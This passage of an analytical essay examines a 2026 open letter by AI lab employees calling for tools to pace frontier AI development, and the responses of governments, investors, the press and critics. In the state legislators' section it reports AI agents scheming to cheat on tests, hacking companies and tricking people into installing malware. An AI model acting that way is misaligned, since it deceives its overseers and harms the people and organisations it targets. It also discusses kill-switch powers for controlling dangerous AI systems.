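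Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence of his sincerity but not of how much he knows. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. This is a forecast, so readers have to judge it on his reasoning.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger kept his job, so he seems to have lost far less by agreeing than Coxon did by resigning. But he is in a much better position to know whether Anthropic has a plan, so on that question his statement is stronger evidence than Coxon's. His case also suggests that criticising Anthropic from the inside was not very risky, at least for senior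 safety staff.

The unnamed employees in Mills's November report didn't stake their reputations on what they said, and readers can't check whether any of them had a grudge or a financial interest. They still took a risk, which the formula defines as the chance of being caught multiplied by the consequences. After October, they knew that a lab might ask to look through their phones. They also had no public credit to gain. The main reason to take them seriously is that more than two dozen people gave a reporter broadly similar accounts, although they may have heard some of the same stories from each other.

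Their anonymity let them say more than the July signers had. They described arguments inside the companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Few people would publicly sign their name and employer to that last claim. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which at least shows the company took that option seriously enough to point out its weakness.

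### Money as a motive

Sceptics see employees' shares in their companies as a reason to distrust their warnings. Saying that a product might escape human control implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which could attract investors. Coxon anticipated this charge in his resignation post, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." The usual reply is that a slowdown would delay products and reduce the value of those same shares.

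Either effect could be larger, but neither gives an ordinary employee much reason to sign or not to sign. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million in shares and the July letter raises their value by 1%, or $20,000. She gets nearly all of that whether or not she signs, because her name is one of 1,134 and its share of the gain is about $18. If the letter lowers the price by 1%, her signature costs her the same $18. Equity can't explain why she signed and a colleague with the same number of shares did not. The approval of her boss or friends could matter much more to her than $18.

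The objection is stronger against a chief executive, whose signature alone can affect the share price and who owns far more shares. It also applies when a company endorses a letter, as does the separate charge that big labs want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Share prices don't yet show which effect is larger. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the morning Mills's November report appeared. One would expect a fall if frightening stories from insiders are bad for business, but this was a single morning, and major news about Nvidia had broken the day before.

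Equity may influence what people believe more than what they sign. Someone whose savings depend on an AI company has a reason to think that its technology will be enormously important, which makes them more likely to warn about powerful AI. They also have a reason to think that its managers are responsible, which makes them less likely to criticize the company. *Pacing the Frontier* is consistent with both effects, since its signers described a dangerous technology and blamed competition rather than any particular lab.

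Anthropic matches employees' donations of equity, about half the staff take part, and the co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit*. Giving shares away weakens the personal motive, but employees still have an interest in a high share price because donors who care about a charity want their gifts to be worth as much as possible.

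Former employees have different interests, and OpenAI tried to use this against the nine who signed the April 2025 letter to two state attorneys general. They argued that OpenAI's restructuring would end its nonprofit's control. The signers included Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, who had both signed *A Right to Warn*. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the plan by comparing its new structure to that of competing labs such as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

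After Goldman's article appeared, the group replied that none of the nine worked at Anthropic. OpenAI may have been thinking of the twelve former employees who had asked to file a court brief earlier that month, since the two groups overlapped. Any signers who still held OpenAI shares also had a financial reason to stay quiet, because the company needed to restructure by the end of the year to receive a $40 billion investment in full.

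The nine made the legal argument that the nonprofit's duty to the public ruled out the plan. The attorneys general could judge that argument without knowing where any of the nine worked, so the aside wouldn't have answered it even if it had been accurate.

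## How have governments, investors and the public responded?

*Pacing the Frontier* addressed its request to the US government, which doesn't appear to have answered publicly. American politicians took many steps on AI in the months around the letter, but some came before it and most of the others came after it without a clear connection to it. A citation is the only clear evidence of a response, and nearly all the people who cited the letter were journalists, campaigners and critics.

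| Date in 2026 | Step | Relation to the letter | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump's executive order on advanced models | Came first | Voluntary government testing before release |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Came first | Emergency power to slow or stop a dangerous system |
| 3 August | Letter from five Democratic senators | Followed it | Unpredictable limits on access to models |
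| 3 September | Statement by sponsors of state AI safety laws | Followed it and used the phrase "pace the frontier" | A pacing agreement between labs |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue on AI | Followed it | AI incidents and superintelligence |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Followed it | Internal controls and outside auditors |
| 6 October | Democrats' questions to the White House | Followed it | The unpublished testing framework |

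### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House five days before the letter, so the bill was not a response to it. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of any system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

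The Hugging Face break-in explains the timing well enough. OpenAI had disclosed it two days before, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) said it set off the calls for a kill switch. Employees were already circulating the petition by then, so the sponsors could have heard of the petition, but nothing suggests that they had.

The bill also targets individual systems, whereas the signers wanted tools to control the speed of all frontier AI development, in more than one country. An official could use the bill to stop a system that had become dangerous, but the lab could go on training the next one. Requiring labs to be able to throttle their systems might be a useful part of those tools, but it wouldn't let an inspector check whether a lab had slowed down.

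### Washington after the letter

The best evidence that the White House took any interest in pacing is Sam Altman's account of his talks with officials. "We've talked about the need to pace it as the models get more capable," he told reporters on 29 July, according to Axios. He didn't say when they had talked, whether the letter came up or what the officials thought.

Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, raised a different concern in a letter to senior administration officials on 3 August. They complained that the government's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting models was harming American competitiveness, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, which doesn't mention the staff letter. They argued that customers who feared losing access overnight might switch to Chinese models, and they wanted Congress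 to help write a lasting set of rules.

Their letter exposes a problem with the July request, in which most signers were asking Washington to extend something they probably hadn't seen. The request asked the government to build "on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which probably refers to Trump's June executive order. That order asked companies to submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. By early August the White House had reportedly met its deadline for a testing framework, but it hadn't said what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Democrats were still asking for these details two months later, according to Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

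Trump's own remarks come closest to a refusal. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. He spoke after AI executives had urged caution, and he doesn't appear to have mentioned their employees. Someone can oppose slowing AI now and still fund research into how to slow it later, but officials who hear the president talk this way are unlikely to propose a programme for that purpose.

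On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Outside auditors could one day do some of the checking needed to pace AI development. Press accounts don't describe any way to slow development or any role for other countries, and they don't connect the accord with the staff statement.

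The US–China dialogue is closer to the "international effort" that the signers wanted. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on superintelligence, Reuters reported. An incident channel helps after something has gone wrong, whereas pacing would require each country to check beforehand what the other was training, which is much more intrusive. Neither government seems to have mentioned the letter, and the summit was held for other reasons.

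Other members of Congress kept writing letters in the autumn. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of a White House task force on superintelligence. They asked the White House for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to cybersecurity threats from AI. Greg Casar, the congressman who showed the clearest interest in hearing from staff, was responding to the anonymous accounts in November.

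### The state legislators' letter

The government response closest in substance came from five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. They wrote *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) on 3 September. One of them, Scott Wiener, also wrote SB 1047, the bill that lab employees had supported two years earlier.

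The legislators asked all frontier labs to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The labs would negotiate it together, and third parties could independently verify that they were following it. The legislators wrote that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They cited recent reports of AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

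They never cite the staff letter. Their wording is so close to the letter's that they had probably read it or read about it, but by September the phrase was common enough that they could have picked it up elsewhere. Their statement followed the letter and used its vocabulary, but that is not enough to conclude that the letter caused it.

The two texts differ in what they ask and of whom.

| | *Pacing the Frontier* | State legislators' statement |
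|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The US government | The frontier labs |
| Request | Support work on tools for pacing | Set up a pacing agreement |
| Timing | None given | Immediately |
| When to slow down | If society needs to buy time | Until safety progress has clearly overtaken the race for capability |
| Who checks | Not stated | Independent third parties |

The staff wanted the government to act first because they thought companies couldn't slow down without help. The legislators thought government was too slow and wanted the companies to act first, though they added that a framework shouldn't replace state, federal or international action. Under the legislators' approach, labs could start talking without waiting for Congress, but antitrust law may make competitors nervous about such talks. Legislators who sponsor AI laws could have offered to help with that problem, at least in their own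 states, but they didn't mention it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October, three months after endorsing the letter. US securities law requires companies that want to sell shares to tell investors what could go wrong, so the prospectus is a good place to check whether Anthropic regarded staff dissent or voluntary slowdowns as a business risk.

Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages (28%) to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. Coverage of the filing doesn't appear to report any reference to *Pacing the Frontier* or other staff statements. This is reasonable evidence that the letter wasn't a prominent risk in the filing, but weaker evidence that it was absent, because a passing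 mention in such a long document would be easy to miss.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company acknowledged concern about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" even "within our organization". That phrase is the nearest thing to a mention of staff opinion. Anthropic was telling investors that some of its own people are worried. Nolan, not the company, added that employees had discussed the risks publicly.

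Other warnings touch on staff without being about dissent:

- Anthropic might not be able to keep key employees, as the Associated Press noted.
- Outsiders could pressure employees to hand over sensitive data, or take jobs at the company under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.
- People might object to the positions the company takes on political and social issues, or to its failure to take one, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

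A wave of resignations over safety would fall under the first, and a dispute over a petition might fall under the third. A lawyer could therefore argue that Anthropic had protected itself even though it named no letter.

The company was more direct about slowing down. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that it told investors its safety precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals under fewer restrictions. So a voluntary slowdown does appear as a risk, at least when it results from such precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. After the listing, Amodei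 announced a six-week delay to the next training run, which supports his point about sacrifices.

The letter's central worry reached investors through Anthropic's prospectus, even if the letter itself didn't. The signers feared that capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and the prospectus warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The similarity shows that the company's lawyers were content to put the concern in a legal document, but not that anyone copied the letter, because Anthropic had published research on the same worry in June.

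Companies tend to list every risk they can because investors who lose money can sue a company that hid an important one. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. Listing a risk is therefore much weaker evidence of what executives believe than delaying a product would be. David Hsu of the Wharton School judged Anthropic's risk section more harshly, saying the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting "that capability could outpace safety".

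Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's core business plan was to "close the loop", meaning to have its AI build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't. The letter's signers wanted a way to pace this same process. Someone can consistently race while there is no agreement and still want one. But an investor who read only the plan would not have known that the chief executive had signed the letter.

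Anthropic amended the filing around the start of November and added new text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Most coverage of the amendment was about money.

### Shareholders and share prices

No one appears to have published an analysis of how the letter affected share prices on 28 or 29 July. Axios observed that about 40% of the stock market was by then "tied to the AI narrative", but this figure measures how much investors had at stake rather than how they responded to the letter.

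The effect would be hard to find anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI, which supplied three-quarters of the signers, weren't listed on any exchange. Alphabet and Meta were, but they earn most of their money from advertising. To measure a reaction, an analyst would compare a share's movement that day with the movement one would expect from the market as a whole:

a = R − βM

where R is the share's return, M is the market's return, β is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and a is the part left over. If a is usually anywhere between −1.5% and +1.5% on a day without news, a letter that moved the price by 0.5% would be invisible. There was also a lot of other news. OpenAI's break-in was a week old, companies had just published their letter on open-weight models, and late July is when large technology companies usually report their results. Bloomberg had also reported on the petition before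 its launch, so some investors would already have known.

Anthropic's later valuations don't show whether investors approved of the letter. Yeni Şafak reported that the company's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by the time of the filing in October, and linked the fall to slower growth and cheaper competitors. Investors who bought shares in November were buying a fast-growing company, and may have given no thought to the letter.

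Shareholders also have little power to act on any view they form. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest, elects a majority of the board. Employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of share that lets them vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz noted that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On some questions, Anthropic's staff therefore have more formal influence than a pension fund that owns a billion dollars of its stock. In a future disagreement about pacing, employees could use those votes as well as sign open letters.

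Share prices would in any case be a poor guide to the letter's most serious worry, because investors can't profit from correctly predicting extinction the way they can from predicting a recession. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* made the point with a mock list of risk factors. In its real list, which Nolan quoted, Anthropic warns of a more practical problem, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

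### What the headlines said

The letter drew its largest response from the press, which often described a stronger request than the signers had made. In CNN's report, Hadas Gold opened by saying that top staff had urged the government "to slow the pace" of AI development, and gave the actual request, for an international effort to develop tools, in the next sentence.

Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, made a different substitution in Engadget's headline.

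| Writer or outlet | What the headline says staff wanted | How it differs from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, CNN | "a slowdown in AI development" | They asked for the means to slow down |
| Washenko, Engadget | "regulation" | Tools might lead to rules, but the request contains none |
| Nolan, Fortune | Help with "an AI slowdown plan" | Close, though a plan suggests that someone intends to slow down |
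| Le360 | For the government to "deliberately pace" development | Leaves out the tools, so the government would be doing the pacing |
| Stan | "a way to pace AI" | Accurate |

Some of this is because "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" is hard to fit in a headline, and "slowdown" is a familiar word. Reporters who had more room described the request more accurately. Nolan wrote in the first paragraph that the tools were for slowing down AI "if it ever becomes necessary", and The Indian Express printed the request in full, along with several signers' comments.

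The error still changed the argument that followed. People who thought the staff had demanded a slowdown asked why those employees didn't slow down themselves, or what China would do in the meantime. Those are fair questions about a slowdown, but less pressing for a research programme.

Outside experts mostly took the letter as a warning. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that "such strong consensus" among bitter rivals deserved attention. The rivalry makes the list of signers more impressive, but "consensus" is too strong a word for a letter signed by about 4% of staff at the three companies with the most signers. David Krueger, founder of the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signers had "a general sense of uneasiness" that came from several causes, which fits the range of their comments.

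### Polls and protests

No pollster appears to have published a survey about *Pacing the Frontier*, or about how much people trust warnings from AI company staff. General polls on AI are no substitute, because fear of AI and trust in these employees don't always go together. People may be frightened of AI and still think that employees exaggerate its power in order to raise the value of their shares, or they may trust the employees completely and want faster progress because AI might cure diseases.

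A pollster could test how much the letter's influence depends on its source by showing all respondents the same seven sentences, telling a third that lab employees wrote them, a third that chief executives did and a third that professors did, and then comparing support across the groups. The poll would be cheap to run, and would also show whether the public finds employees more believable than their bosses, as most discussion of these letters assumes.

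The public has shown signs of hostility to AI, but these have no clear connection with the letter. In August, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, took questions from possible investors. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report, based on unnamed sources, that the company's prospectus would treat public anger over AI and data centres as a key risk. The published prospectus warned that an incident at any frontier lab could cause a "public backlash" and sweeping regulation.

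On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Zvi listed a protest at the company and a discussion of suing AI companies to make them stop. Those campaigners wanted much more than the signers had asked for. People were protesting against AI companies well before July 2026, so the letter may have had nothing to do with this protest.

### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky complained that the companies could stop by themselves. The signers hadn't asked anyone to stop, but it is still fair to ask why Amodei, if he believes the race is dangerous, needs Washington's help to leave it.

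The usual answer is the collective action problem that the signers described. It takes the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In this example, two labs each get a score from 0 to 4 for each outcome. The numbers are invented, and the first number in each cell is lab A's score.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
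| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore races, and B does the same for the same reason, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by slowing. Sinofsky's advice would move A from 1 to 0 and B from 1 to 4, while B kept racing.

The tools the signers want would change the scores. Suppose that a lab caught racing pays a penalty p, and that inspectors catch it with probability q. Slowing becomes the better choice for both labs if

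q × p > 1

If the penalty is 2, inspectors must catch a cheat more than half the time to deter cheating. Without inspectors, the chance of catching one, q, is zero, so no penalty is large enough. This would explain why labs, as Nolan reported, wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

Anthropic had used a similar argument to defend weakening its safety policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay published a week before the letter. According to the essay, GovAI, an AI policy research group, largely accepted this argument. GovAI thought a promise nobody would keep was worse than an honest account of the constraints, but pointed out that many companies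 had modelled their policies on Anthropic's. If so, Anthropic's decision could make it easier for others to weaken their policies too.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how expensive a pause would be. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported. After a six-month pause, it would have no models that new to sell, and many customers would leave for a rival's newer ones unless every lab had paused. Anthropic had also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it would owe regardless of its sales.

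Labs still have some choice despite these figures. Anthropic chose to sign those contracts, and Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion, enough to survive a modest delay. It later put off a training run without any agreement with its rivals. Labs can also take steps that the table leaves out, such as slowing a little, publishing more about their internal models or letting in inspectors. John Schulman, who signed the letter, wrote that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, "even before the USG gets involved". The companies could do more on their own, though Sinofsky was wrong to suggest that stopping would be easy.

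### Would China wait?

The economist Christian Catalini objected that China would not wait while American labs slowed down. Others had made this argument before the letter existed. In June the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued against a licensing agency for AI modelled on the one for medicines. He said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

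The downside of a slowdown depends on the size of the lead, which people measure in different ways. Yeni Şafak cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, many of which are Chinese, trailed closed ones by about four months. But in November Zvi pointed to a very large gap between open and closed models in one set of rankings and wrote that no open model had yet matched Anthropic's Fable class.

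If China kept its usual pace, a six-week delay by every American lab would use up 15% to 23% of the lead that Sacks described, or about 35% of a four-month lead. A six-month pause would use up most or all of the lead. These are probably overestimates, because trailing developers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed. But they could be underestimates if a pause encouraged China to invest more.

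Catalini's objection counts against a slowdown by the United States alone, but the signers asked for an international effort. Some experts told Nolan that a deal could resemble nuclear arms control, with limits on both sides and a way to verify them.

The letter gives no reason to think that China would agree, and an international effort that included only Britain, Japan and France would barely answer the objection. The comparison with arms control also depends on someone inventing the verification tools, because training runs are harder to count than missile silos. That is a good argument for doing the research first. If it succeeds, negotiators will have something to offer that both sides can check, and the United States will have lost only some money, and no time, if it fails.

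Fear of China also carries a risk. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, compared the race to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. If he is right, the objection that "every month counts" is also an example of the problem.

### Would regulation suit the signers' employers?

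Another suspicion is that the labs invited regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Rules can do this in at least two ways.

One is cost. Suppose inspections cost each lab $50 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. At that quarterly revenue, it would pay less than 0.1% of its annual revenue for inspections, while a start-up with annual sales of $100 million would pay half of its revenue.

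Rules can also protect the position of the leading companies. If no company may exceed a certain level of capability, those already there keep their customers, and those behind lose the chance to overtake them. Developers of open-weight models might suffer most, because regulators can't recall a model once people have downloaded it and might decide that the only safe option is to ban its release.

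The established labs had competitors to worry about. Yeni Şafak reported that the price of processing text with AI had fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so it had a profitable position to defend.

The letter is an odd way to defend it, though, because a limit would affect the signers' own employers first. The request covers the frontier of automated AI development, where very few companies work, and a start-up with $100 million in sales is unlikely to be one of them. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it couldn't automate its research, so a real limit would threaten its main plan. Cheap competitors could meanwhile catch up to whatever level the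 limit allowed.

Motives can be mixed, and even a sincere request can produce rules that suit the largest companies, because their staff know the subject best and officials will ask them for help. One way to check is to look at the details of any rules proposed. Limits set well above what the leading labs have built would not constrain them. Inspectors whom the labs choose and pay would worry smaller rivals more than the labs. Rules that apply only above a high level of computing power would be harder to explain as an attack on start-ups. The July letter has none of these details, so it can't settle the charge either way. The companies' later proposals for legislation are better evidence.
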